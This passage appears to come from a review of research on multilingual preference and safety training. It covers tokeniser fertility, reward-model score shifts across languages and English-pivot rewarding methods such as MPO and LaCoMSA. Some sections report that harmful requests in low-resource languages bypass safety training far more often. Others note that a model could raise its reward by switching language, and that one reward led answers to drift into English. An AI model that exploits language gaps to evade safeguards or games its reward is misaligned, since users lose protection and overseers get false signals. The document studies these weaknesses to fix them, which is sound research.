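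| Languages aligned with English | Gain in those languages | Gain in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Five weak languages, including Swahili and Welsh | +3.8 | about +0.4 |
| Greek, Hindi, Thai and Turkish | +1.1 | about +1.2 |
| Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese | +0.7 | +0.2 |

Alignment helped the weak languages most, as the account predicts. The high-resource group already had examples of the task, so it had less to gain. But little of the weak languages' improvement transferred to other languages. Aligning the four middle languages helped other languages more, so the best choice of languages to align depends on whether the aim is to improve those languages or others.

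In Qwen2.5, the same training raised the weak languages' score from 41.6 to 46.5, but the model's accuracy at matching translations in the relevant languages did not improve (20.9% without alignment and 20.5% with it). Something other than a better shared space must have contributed to the gain, perhaps just the additional text in those languages.

Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Rethinking what Matters*. They aligned two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, using translations in up to 65 languages, then trained them on language tasks in English only. Scores rose by up to 10 points in low-resource languages absent from pretraining and fell slightly in high-resource languages. A smaller but varied selection of languages worked about as well as all 65. These models classify text rather than write answers, so the size of the gains may not carry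 over to current models.

In He and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-4B, Swahili also gained the most from the English pivot, scoring 6.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. But on Qwen3-8B, Swahili gained only 1.6 points, less than Telugu (2.6) or Chinese (2.1). Ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the larger model to 80% in Swahili, so the pivot had less to correct.

### Safety training that reaches some languages

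Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Language Barrier* that a lack of pretraining can stop preference training from working at all. They first sent GPT-4 the same harmful requests in different languages. In nine high-resource languages, 0% to 2% of its relevant answers were harmful, compared with 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones.

To look for the cause, they trained Llama 2 themselves. They machine-translated HH-RLHF, an English preference dataset, to get comparable data in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They fine-tuned the model on the safe answers, then trained a multilingual reward model on the preference pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful, including for Meta's chat version of the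 model.

| Llama 2, 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning on safe answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

High- and low-resource languages had almost the same share of harmful responses before safety training. Fine-tuning lowered that share by 20 points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones, but reinforcement learning then undid much of the progress in both. The weakest component was the reward model, which ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones. The low-resource result was no better than guessing, even though the model had trained on both groups.

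Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on safe answers in one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, while training in a low-resource language helped neither group. This is some of the clearest evidence that low-resource languages can be poor sources as well as poor targets. It conflicts with the good results for Bengali in reasoning, but those came from newer base models that generated their own answers, whereas Shen and colleagues' model had about 90% English pretraining and was trained to imitate machine-translated text.

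The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is in pretraining, because balanced training data did not produce balanced results. That is plausible, but translation errors could also be the cause, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment. The same 1.3-billion-parameter translation model produced the training data and the test requests, and translated the answers back into English for GPT-4 to judge. The shares of harmful answers in low-resource languages also leave out most of the model's answers, because only 28% were relevant enough to count after fine-tuning.

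Shen and colleagues' direct test of the pretraining explanation is also weak. They repeated the fine-tuning with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. The share of harmful responses fell by 2.4 points in low-resource languages, from 70.6% to 68.2%, and by the same amount in high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. Shen and colleagues say that ALMA's additional text includes low-resource languages, but Liu and Niehues, who reused ALMA's translation data, list only Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese alongside English. If the additional pretraining covered the same languages, ALMA was trained on no more Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu than Llama 2, and the test could not have shown whether more text in those languages would close the gap.

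## Tokenisation, uncertainty and reward scores across 23 languages

More Hausa pretraining text would remove only one of the differences between how a model handles Hausa and English. A tokeniser built mainly from English text also splits Hausa words into more pieces, so the model has to judge the same answer over more tokens. This could make its scores less precise or skew them, even in a language it had otherwise learned well.

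### Tokens per word

A text with T tokens and W words has fertility F = T/W. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured fertility with GPT-5's tokeniser on professional translations of the same sentences. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how many words fit into 4,096 tokens, a limit that matters for truncation.

| Language | Tokens per word | Words in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
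| English | 1.22 | 3,360 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 2,190 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1,810 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 1,490 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 460 |
| Bambara in the N'Ko script | 10.86 | 380 |

These gaps are smaller than the largest one in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), where Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Somide uses the ratio of two languages' fertilities to measure how many more tokens one needs to say the same thing, which overstates the difference for some languages. Zulu often uses one word where English uses several, so a Zulu translation has fewer words.

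Fertility also depends on the tokeniser. Amharic has 7.4 times the fertility of English with GPT-5's tokeniser but only 2.5 times with Gemma 4's, which has a larger vocabulary. Languages with plenty of text can still have high token counts. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 4.8 uses 11% more tokens than the median model for Bulgarian and 92% more for German.

Unequal training data only partly explain why some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages, and found differences even with equal amounts of data and equal vocabulary sizes. Changing the vocabulary size, or the rules for dividing text before tokenisation, reduced these differences.

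### What extra tokens could do to a reward

The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model is a sum with one term per token:

r(x,y) = β · Σ log(π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)).

Suppose an answer takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, and each token's term has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With β at 0.1, the error in the reward is 0.1 × √20 = 0.45 in English and 0.1 × √60 = 0.77 in the other language, about 1.7 times as large.

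Suppose that the better of two such answers should score 0.7 higher in both languages. Each answer's score has its own error, so the reward margin has an error of 0.63 in English and 1.10 in the other language. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model ranks the pair correctly 87% of the time in English and 74% in the other language, although the difference in meaning is the same.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Once a model has produced the first piece of a long word, the remaining pieces may be almost certain and add hardly any error. If errors within a word rise and fall together, the total error could be up to three times as large. If every extra token carried its own share of the difference in meaning, the true lead would triple and the longer version would be easier to rank. The calculation also applies only to implicit rewards. An ordinary reward model scores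 the whole answer once, so extra tokens would have to harm its accuracy in some other way, for example through poorly trained embeddings of the kind Hong and colleagues looked for in token norms.

Length penalties are a more direct problem. Some training methods subtract a small amount from the reward for each token to discourage rambling. At 0.01 points per token, an answer that is ten words longer than its rival loses 0.12 points in English, 0.19 in Swahili and 0.90 in Amharic, which is enough to overturn a lead of 0.7. Developers could avoid this by counting words or characters, or by comparing each answer with the usual length in its own language.

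Truncation can also remove the text that a preference label was based on. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) limited training examples to 4,096 tokens on every preference dataset except HH-RLHF. Few English conversations are that long, but at the fertility in the table, an Amharic conversation would reach the limit after about 460 words. If two worked solutions differ only in their last line and both lose it, the model is trained to prefer one of two identical texts.

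### Tokenisers and transfer

Researchers could measure how tokenisation affects preference transfer by training several models on the same text with different tokenisers, giving each model the same preference data and comparing the results across languages. A brief search found no such experiment, so an effect is plausible but unmeasured.

The closest controlled test measures only how well models predict text. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared 54 tokenisers by training a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each, keeping the corpus, architecture and number of training tokens fixed. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode a byte of text (lower is better). The choice of tokeniser mattered in all 31 languages, and more in those with less training text (rank correlation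 −0.52).

When the researchers tried to help the languages with the least text by giving them the largest shares of the tokeniser's training sample, performance worsened most in those languages. Tamil received the largest share, and its bits per byte rose by 0.267. The rise was about half as large when the language model saw each document only once. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model saw too little Tamil text to learn embeddings for the additional tokens.

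Within a language, tokenisers with higher fertility tended to give worse predictions. This is partly because the number of training tokens was fixed, so a model that used more tokens per sentence was trained on less text. The same happens in preference training when developers fix the number of tokens rather than the number of answer pairs.

Tests on finished models don't settle the matter either. Somide compared GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages with their fertility relative to English and found practically no correlation (0.04). Wolof has a fairly low fertility and an average accuracy of 37%, while Amharic has by far the highest fertility and an average accuracy of 59%. Somide concludes that fertility and accuracy measure separate disadvantages. But with only 15 languages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the data can't rule out a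 moderate effect.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives better evidence that tokenisation is only part of the explanation. It examines a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to its assistant persona. The more tokens a language needed, the less its direction resembled the English one (rank correlation −0.88). However, a language's share of the web still predicted the resemblance after the analysis controlled for token counts. Although the persona is not a preference signal, a preference learned in English would have to pass through the same kind of internal representation.

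Researchers could run the missing experiment without pretraining a model from scratch. *TokAlign++* (2026) replaces the English-biased tokeniser of an existing model, Pythia, with Gemma's and then briefly adapts the model. This shortened tokenised text in fifteen languages by 47.6% on average. The paper tests the method on text prediction and standard tasks, but researchers could also give the original and adapted models the same preference training.

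### Higher scores for languages with less text

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested how language affects reward scores when the content stays the same. They used M-RewardBench (Gureja and colleagues, 2025), which extends the English RewardBench to 22 more languages with what Zhou and colleagues describe as professional human translations.

The experiment used eight evaluators. Four were general or specialised language models that received a prompt in the language of the test and rated an answer from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers scored only the rejected answer from each pair, because preferred answers tend to bunch near the top of the scale.

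The next table shows 13 of the 23 languages. The reward scores are averages over four models after rescaling, with 0 as the overall average. The accuracy column averages the same four models' results on chat and safety pairs.

| Language | Judges' rating of rejected answers (1–5) | Reward score of rejected answers | Reward models' pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 | 93.8% |
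| Russian | 3.35 | +0.07 | 89.6% |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 | 89.5% |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 | 89.1% |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 | 87.5% |
| Korean | 3.46 | +0.07 | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 | 85.9% |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | +0.21 | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 3.46 | −0.14 | 85.4% |
| Arabic | 3.39 | +0.22 | 83.9% |
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 | 83.6% |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 | 82.9% |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 | 79.5% |

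Languages with a smaller share of the web received higher scores. The rank correlation between web share and score was −0.81 for the reward models and weaker for the judges. Evaluators broadly agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest but much less on the order in between, and some pairs of evaluators were almost uncorrelated.

"Lower-resource" in the title is relative. Zhou and colleagues label all 23 languages high- or mid-resource, and *Lost in Translation* also counts none of M-RewardBench's languages as low-resource. The pattern may not extend to low-resource languages such as Swahili or Yoruba.

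To see the practical effect, the researchers set one threshold for all languages at the median score and counted how many answers passed in each. The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates reached 43 points on hard chat prompts and averaged 33 points across four prompt categories. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency, with gaps of 14 to 33 points.

### Leniency or missed mistakes

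Only one of the eight evaluators averages above 90% pairwise accuracy, and the others range from 80.0% to 88.5%. According to the paper's abstract, the usual test does not reveal the bias because the evaluators reach more than 90%, but that figure overstates how well they rank answers. One Llama-based reward model ranked 97% of chat pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew, little better than guessing.

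Accuracy also tends to be lower in languages with higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.73 across all 23 languages, calculated from the published averages. The reward models were least accurate in the four languages with the highest scores and most accurate in English, which has the lowest score.

This suggests a simpler explanation than a general tendency to score Hebrew answers higher. The test scored only rejected answers, so a reward model that fails to detect mistakes in Hebrew will score those answers too high. It may also fail to detect the strengths of the preferred answers and score them too low. Hebrew scores would then be closer together but not higher overall. The spread of scores partly fits this explanation. It was widest in English, with a standard deviation of 5.9, and narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at 4.7.

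Scoring the preferred answers as well would help separate the two explanations. A general shift would raise their scores along with those of the rejected answers, whereas a failure to recognise mistakes and merits would bring the two groups' scores closer together. That failure can't explain everything, because the reward models gave rejected answers in Chinese and Indonesian some of the lowest scores, despite being clearly less accurate in those languages than in English.

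Newer evaluators have smaller accuracy gaps between languages. Anugraha and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 86.6% on M-RewardBench and 88.8% on the English RewardBench. A 49-billion-parameter judge trained on multilingual preferences scored 89.0% and 89.6%. The multilingual averages could still hide a weak result in one language. *Lost in Translation* gives separate results for 25 languages, though for pairs of answers about images. GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in both Bengali and Kazakh, so a strong judge can rank answers almost as well in a language with little text as in English. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether the judge's scores are also comparable across languages.

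### Uncertainty or token counts

Zhou and colleagues propose that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. Their main measure of uncertainty is the negative log-likelihood of an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T, given the instruction c:

NLL = −Σ log P(tⱼ | t₍<ⱼ₎, c).

A high total means that the underlying language model assigned the answer a low probability. The researchers sum surprisal over tokens rather than averaging it, because an average would hide the extra surprisal in a language that the tokeniser splits finely. This is sound in principle, because a model that was good at Hebrew would easily predict the later pieces of each word, so the total would not grow just because there were more pieces.

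Languages with higher totals received higher rewards, with a rank correlation of +0.81. But the published values for one of the Llama-based reward models cast doubt on what the total measures. The last column shows the total divided by the average per token, which is approximately the length of an answer.

| Language | Total NLL | NLL per token | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 |
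| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 |

For the Llama models, the surprise per token is almost the same in every language, so the total is little more than a token count multiplied by 33, and the analysis can't separate uncertainty from tokenisation. An average of 33 is also implausibly high for a working language model. Guessing evenly among the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give an average of only ln(128,000) = 11.8, so there was probably an error in the calculation. Totals for the Gemma-based reward model, from 559 to 954, are much more believable, and their correlation with the scores was +0.51.

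Three other measures don't use token probabilities. Two come from one of the reward models, which predicts five separate qualities of an answer and estimates the error of each prediction. The researchers measured how much the five predictions disagreed and, separately, how large the estimated errors were. The third measure is semantic entropy, which they used for two of the prompted judges. The judge writes five explained verdicts on the same answer, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. The entropy is −Σ p · log p, where p is each group's share of the verdicts. Five matching verdicts give an entropy of 0, while a split of three to two gives 0.67.

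| Measure | Correlation with score across languages | Correlation across individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five predicted qualities | +0.73 | +0.92 |
| Estimated error of the predictions | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 70B | +0.65 | +0.24 |

These results are better evidence for a link with uncertainty, but each measure has a weakness. The disagreement and the score come from the same five predictions, so their correlation of +0.92 may be partly arithmetic, because the distances between the five numbers can grow when the numbers themselves grow. Semantic entropy avoids that problem but needs a second model to group matching verdicts. If that model is worse at Hindi than at English, it will treat too many Hindi verdicts as different. The correlations across individual answers are also weak for both judges.

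Zhou and colleagues then tested whether knowing the language helps to predict reward scores once the total NLL is known. It did in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category, explaining between 1 and 19 additional percentage points of the variation. Total NLL therefore doesn't account for all of the difference between languages, though uncertainty could still be the whole cause if total NLL measures it poorly.

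Within a single language, more surprising answers often did not score higher, although they should have if uncertainty raised scores directly. One reward model gave them lower scores on hard chat prompts and higher scores on safety prompts in all 23 languages. For this model, an answer's total surprisal is nearly proportional to its token count, so the reversal may only mean that the model scores long answers lower on hard chat prompts and higher on safety prompts.

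The cause of the shift therefore remains open. Nobody has changed an evaluator's uncertainty, or its tokeniser, and watched the scores follow.

### Amharic and the effect of script

Script could matter independently of the amount of text, but the two are hard to separate. In Zhou and colleagues' results, languages written in the Latin alphabet tend to receive lower scores. Many of these languages also have the most text. Meister and colleagues report the same overlap between script and resource level among their 31 languages.

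Galatolo and Beloucif found a possible script effect in a different kind of experiment. They recorded a model's internal activations for preferred and rejected answers, then trained a linear probe (a very small classifier) to distinguish them. On conversations in seven well-resourced languages, including Russian, Chinese and Japanese, the probes were 65% to 69% accurate. They also trained probes on sentiment labels for African languages. Most of these were at least 70% accurate, with a high of 84% for Mozambican Portuguese, but accuracy for Amharic was only 58% to 60%.

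They blame Amharic's writing system without testing that explanation. Russian, Chinese and Japanese don't use the Latin alphabet either, so any effect of Amharic's script would have to come from something more specific, such as the number of tokens per word or the amount of Amharic in pretraining. Splitting words into many tokens doesn't rule out good performance. In Somide's comparison, GPT-4o answered 71.8% of language-inference questions correctly in both Amharic and Sesotho, although Sesotho has less than a fifth as many tokens per word. A fairer test of the script explanation would compare probes on models whose tokenisers cover the Ethiopic script well with probes on models whose tokenisers cover it badly. It would also need to use real preferences, since recognising a happy message is not the same as choosing the better of two answers.

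### Order and scale

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so preference training does not push a reward model to use the same scale in every language. A model trained on English preferences can therefore rank Hindi answers correctly but score them on a different scale.

A similar split appears within a single dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes were 5 to 15 points less accurate at labelling one answer as preferred or rejected than at comparing two. They were useful for ranking answers, but their scores had no reliable cutoff between preferred and rejected ones.

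Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 1 and a bad answer −1 in English, but scores the same answers 2 and 0.5 in Hindi. It ranks them correctly in both languages, but with a threshold of 0, the bad answer passes only in Hindi. A developer who used this threshold to clean multilingual training data would keep too many bad Hindi answers.

Pooling causes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. If training subtracts the average of all four scores, 0.625, the bad English answer gets −1.625 and the bad Hindi one only −0.125, so the model learns much less from the Hindi mistake. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the average for each prompt, which gives −1 in English and −0.75 in Hindi. That works only if all the answers to a prompt are in the same language. Otherwise, as Zhou and colleagues warn, the model could raise its reward by switching to a language with higher scores.

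DPO on pairs within one language is safer because it uses only the order of the responses, not their scores. The same is true of best-of-n selection when all the candidates are in one language. But a reward model that ranks many Hebrew pairs wrongly will still produce bad training data, even if the developer keeps the languages separate.

The simplest correction is to subtract each language's average score from its individual scores. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, this reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. They also report that it removed all differences between the languages' average scores, but it would do that whatever caused the differences.

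Part of the remaining gap comes from the narrower spread of scores in some languages, which subtracting a constant can't fix. The spread also matters in reinforcement learning, as the weak results of the Russian reward model in the summarisation experiment may show. Dividing each language's scores by their spread would make them comparable, but it would also amplify errors where the spread is narrow because the model doesn't separate good answers from bad.

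## Using English to score answers in other languages

Putting scores on a common scale doesn't help if a reward model can't distinguish a good Swahili answer from a bad one. Several methods avoid this problem by taking the preference signal from English, where most models score answers most accurately, and using it to train the model in other languages. These methods cost little because they don't need annotators who speak those languages. However, the standard for a good Swahili answer then comes from a scorer trained in English.

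### Ten answers and an English prompt

The best-documented example is implicit cross-lingual rewarding, the method of Yang and colleagues. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through DPO on UltraFeedback, in English only. They then took 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used Google Translate to put them into Spanish, Russian, German and French. Each round of training has four steps:

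1. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, in Russian for example.
2. Each answer y gets the score β log(π(y|x_en)/π_ref(y|x_en)) − α|y|. Here x_en is the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer only in Russian, and |y| is the length of the answer.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, which goes with the original Russian prompt.
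4. DPO trains the model on the pairs from all languages, including English. An extra term in the loss, −log π(y_w|x)/|y_w|, makes the preferred answer itself more likely, because DPO on its own can widen the margin while both answers become less likely.

The new model then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

The length penalty can change which answer wins. If α is 0.004, an answer with an implicit reward of 2.0 and a length of 400 scores 0.4, while one with a reward of 1.6 and a length of 250 scores 0.6, so the shorter answer wins. Yang and colleagues set α separately for each language so that preferred and rejected answers are about equally long on average. This avoids most of the unfairness of applying the same per-token penalty to every language. Without the penalty, the model's answers after one round averaged 2,474 characters instead of 2,024, and its length-controlled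 win rate was 14.3% instead of 16.5%.

These comparisons are against GPT-4 Turbo, so a 50% win rate would mean the model matched it. Over two rounds, the average win rate in the five languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. Roughly half of the apparent gain therefore came from longer answers. The method needs little data, since 1,000 prompts per language gave most of the first round's improvement.

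### What the English prompt contributes

To check the preference signal, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer in 100 preference pairs per language. They compared their method with two other ways of using the same scorer, and with a reward model trained on natural multilingual preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. The win rates below are averages over Spanish, Russian, German and French after one round.

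| How the answers were scored | Agreement with GPT-4o, five languages | Agreement without English | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | – | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Under the English prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 20.7% | 15.5% |
| Under the prompt in the target language | 0.59 | 0.56 | 18.6% | 12.5% |
| After translation into English | 0.52 | 0.47 | 11.9% | 7.3% |
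| By the multilingual reward model | 0.63 | 0.62 | – | – |

The first two methods use the same scorer on answers in the same language, so comparing them isolates the effect of the prompt. An English prompt raises agreement by about nine points for languages other than English. The scorer seems to apply its English preferences to a Russian answer more reliably when the prompt is in English. With an English prompt, it beats the multilingual reward model by only three points, which is too small a difference to be sure of with 400 pairs.

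However, the English prompt comes with an instruction to answer in the target language, and the target-language prompt does not. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, found that the same starting model answered in the wrong language for 16% to 29% of test prompts in these four languages. GPT-4o's instructions for judging the pairs list using the right language as the first rule for a good answer. Some of the nine points may therefore come from spotting answers in the wrong language rather than from judging their content better. Yang and colleagues didn't test the English prompt without the instruction, which could have separated the two effects.

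Wrong-language answers may also explain why translation did so badly. If the model answers a Russian question in English, the answer needs no translation and can earn a high score, even though it is of little use to a Russian speaker. The distortion that Yang and colleagues suspect could also contribute.

### Bengali, Thai and Swahili

In a separate run, Yang and colleagues trained the same model on Bengali, Thai, Swahili and English. The table gives the win rate, with the length-controlled figure in brackets.

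| Language | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 14.17% (10.29%) | 27.83% (21.52%) | 29.55% (23.19%) |
| Bengali | 4.35% (2.95%) | 10.23% (5.85%) | 14.09% (7.85%) |
| Swahili | 3.43% (2.61%) | 4.98% (2.82%) | 6.28% (3.21%) |

The method helped all three languages, but Swahili lagged far behind. After adjusting for length, Swahili gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 805 test prompts. Thai did better than any of the four European languages in the main experiment, despite having a much smaller share of the web. The model was already winning more often in Thai than in Spanish before training, so its initial ability in a language is a better guide to these results than the language's resource level.

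This pattern makes sense for a method that selects from the model's own answers. If all ten Swahili answers are poor, even a perfect scorer can only choose the least bad one. The English prompt might also work less well for Swahili than for French, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure agreement in these three languages. A strong judge could help test these explanations by picking the best of the ten Swahili answers. If training on the judge's picks helped no more than training on the scorer's, the limit would be the quality of the answers the model can write.

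### Matching the English margin

*MPO* (multilingual reward gap optimisation) applies a similar idea to safety. It starts from the observation that models prefer safe answers to unsafe ones more strongly in English than in other languages. The measure is a margin between average log-probabilities per token:

m = log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x)/|y_l|,

where y_w is a refusal and y_l is a harmful answer. The next table compares this margin with the ordinary DPO margin (with β = 1) and with the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

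| Llama 3.1 8B | Margin per token | DPO margin | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 27.0 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 27.9 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 25.1 | 22% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 32.2 | 55% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 29.8 | 57% |

The margin per token follows safety closely, but the DPO margin is largest in Bengali and Swahili, where the model is least safe. The paper attributes this to differences in length, an unsuitable reference model, and a mismatch between the DPO reward and the probabilities that determine what a model writes. Tokenisation probably contributes too, since the DPO margin sums differences over all tokens and Bengali text is split into more of them.

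The large English margin also comes partly from how the researchers made the training pairs. The model wrote the refusals in English, and Google Translate translated them into the other languages. A model tends to assign a higher probability to its own text than to a machine translation of it, so the English margin would be somewhat larger even if the model were equally safe in every language.

MPO trains the model to bring the margin in each target language, m_t, up to the English margin for the same pair, m_en:

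L = (β · m_t − m_en)² + ‖h − h₀‖².

The original, frozen model supplies m_en. The second term keeps the model's internal representation h of English text close to its original value h₀, so that its English doesn't deteriorate. With β at 1, a Swahili margin of 0.05 and an English one of 1.58 give a first term of 2.34. Raising the Swahili margin to 1.2 reduces the term to 0.14, but raising it to 2.0 gives 0.18, so the loss also discourages overshooting. (According to an appendix to the paper, a margin above the English one would stay or grow, but minimising a squared difference shrinks it.) Ordinary DPO has no target margin and always rewards a larger one.

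The researchers trained three models on 100 English pairs and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English. The figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model and training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
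|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| with DPO | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| with MPO | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 2.5% | 20.3% | 14.6% | 11.0% |
| with DPO | 2.2% | 23.8% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| with MPO | 0.6% | 16.5% | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 12.7% | 73.0% | 98.1% | 37.6% |
| with DPO | 11.4% | 69.8% | 98.7% | 36.0% |
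| with MPO | 7.3% | 53.7% | 92.4% | 30.3% |

On Llama, MPO helped Swahili, while DPO on the same pairs had almost no effect. On Qwen, MPO barely helped Swahili. Qwen's Swahili is so weak that it scores 2.4 out of 10 on ordinary conversation. A refusal signal is of little use when the model can't write a coherent refusal, because the test counts an irrelevant answer as a successful attack.

### How much of the signal comes from English

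The paper concludes that the English margin is a uniquely good target, because using Arabic, Bengali or Swahili margins gave worse results. It also reports runs that replaced the English margins with one fixed number for every pair. Sorting all these runs by the size of the target suggests a different interpretation. For runs that used a language's margins as the target, the table gives that language's average margin.

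| Target for the margin (Llama 3.1 8B) | Size | Successful attacks, six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.04 | 58.2% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 44.5% |
| Fixed number | 0.1 | 56.9% |
| Fixed number | 0.5 | 21.2% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 17.0% |
| Fixed number | 1.0 | 7.2% |
| English | 1.58 | 6.0% |
| Fixed number | 1.58 | 5.1% |
| Fixed number | 2.0 | 2.1% |

The attack success rate falls almost steadily as the target margin grows, whether the margin comes from a language or a constant. Bengali was a bad pivot because its margins are close to zero, so training taught the model almost no preference between refusing and complying. A constant of 1.58 did as well as the English margins on safety and slightly worse on general conversation, at 5.17 against 5.25 out of 10. The untrained model also scored 5.17. The exact English value for each pair therefore adds little. English mainly provides a sensible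 size for the margin, since larger constants damaged general ability. At a constant of 2.0, the conversation score fell to 4.47.

The results for Qwen fit this account less well. Its developers trained it heavily in both English and Chinese, and its average margins in the two are nearly equal, at 1.87 and 1.81. Yet Chinese was clearly the better pivot, with 30.3% of attacks succeeding, compared with 35.6% for English. The size of the margin can't explain that difference, and neither can a general advantage of English, since the best pivot was Chinese, the language in which the model was already safest.

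### Treating the English answer as the better one

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, used a simpler signal that works without a scorer. They assumed that a model's English answer is better than its answer to the same question in another language. For example, the model answers a prompt in English and in German, then translates each answer into the other language. In both languages, the answer first written in English is preferred and the one first written in German is rejected. DPO then trains the model on the pairs from both languages.

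The assumption that translated English answers are better than answers written directly in the target language held well for Llama 3 8B Instruct in some languages. GPT-4 gave the model's English answers an average of 9.6 out of 10, but its German answers 4.7 and its Russian answers 2.2. English answers that the model had translated into German and Russian scored 9.0 and 7.8. Much of this gap came from the model's tendency to reply in English to Russian prompts, which translation corrects. The assumption held less well in Spanish, where the model's own answers scored 8.3 and GPT-4 agreed with the assumed ranking for only 57% of pairs, compared with 79% in Japanese.

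The signal is thus strongest in the languages the model handles worst, as long as it can translate into them. Over two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 14.7% to 22.2%. The win rate in Russian rose from 7.8% to 19.3%, but in Spanish it rose only from 18.1% to 21.2%. On school maths, using the method to train in English and four European languages also raised accuracy in Swahili, which wasn't a training language, from 19.2% to 32.8%.

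Starting from the same Instruct model, the group's later method with the English prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.0% after two rounds, compared with a best result of 17.6% for language-imbalance rewarding. Scoring each of ten answers provides more information than a rule that always prefers the English answer.

### Rewarding closeness to English

Tran and colleagues score answers using the shared space in a model's middle layers, without the DPO-trained scorer or translation. The model answers a prompt ten times in English and ten times in another language, such as Russian. Each Russian answer's reward r is its average cosine similarity to the English answers in layer 15 of the model's 32 layers.

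Used alone, this reward favors answers in English, because the answer most similar to an English answer is another English answer. After two rounds of training on r alone, only 0.1% of the model's answers to Russian prompts were in Russian, down from 71%, and the average length-controlled win rate fell from 12.3% to 6.4%. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 10, did not reflect this problem. The Russian score rose from 6.0 to 8.2 after the first round, although 70% of those answers were not in Russian.

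LaCoMSA closes the loophole with a second measurement in the last layer, where languages separate again. For each answer, φ is its similarity to typical Russian text minus its similarity to typical English text. The final reward is

R = r · σ(α(φ − r)),

with α set to 0.5. Suppose a Russian answer has r = 0.90 and φ = 0.3, and an English one has r = 0.95 and φ = −0.3. Their rewards are 0.38 and 0.33, so the Russian answer wins in spite of its lower similarity. With this correction, 84% of answers to Russian prompts were in Russian after two rounds.

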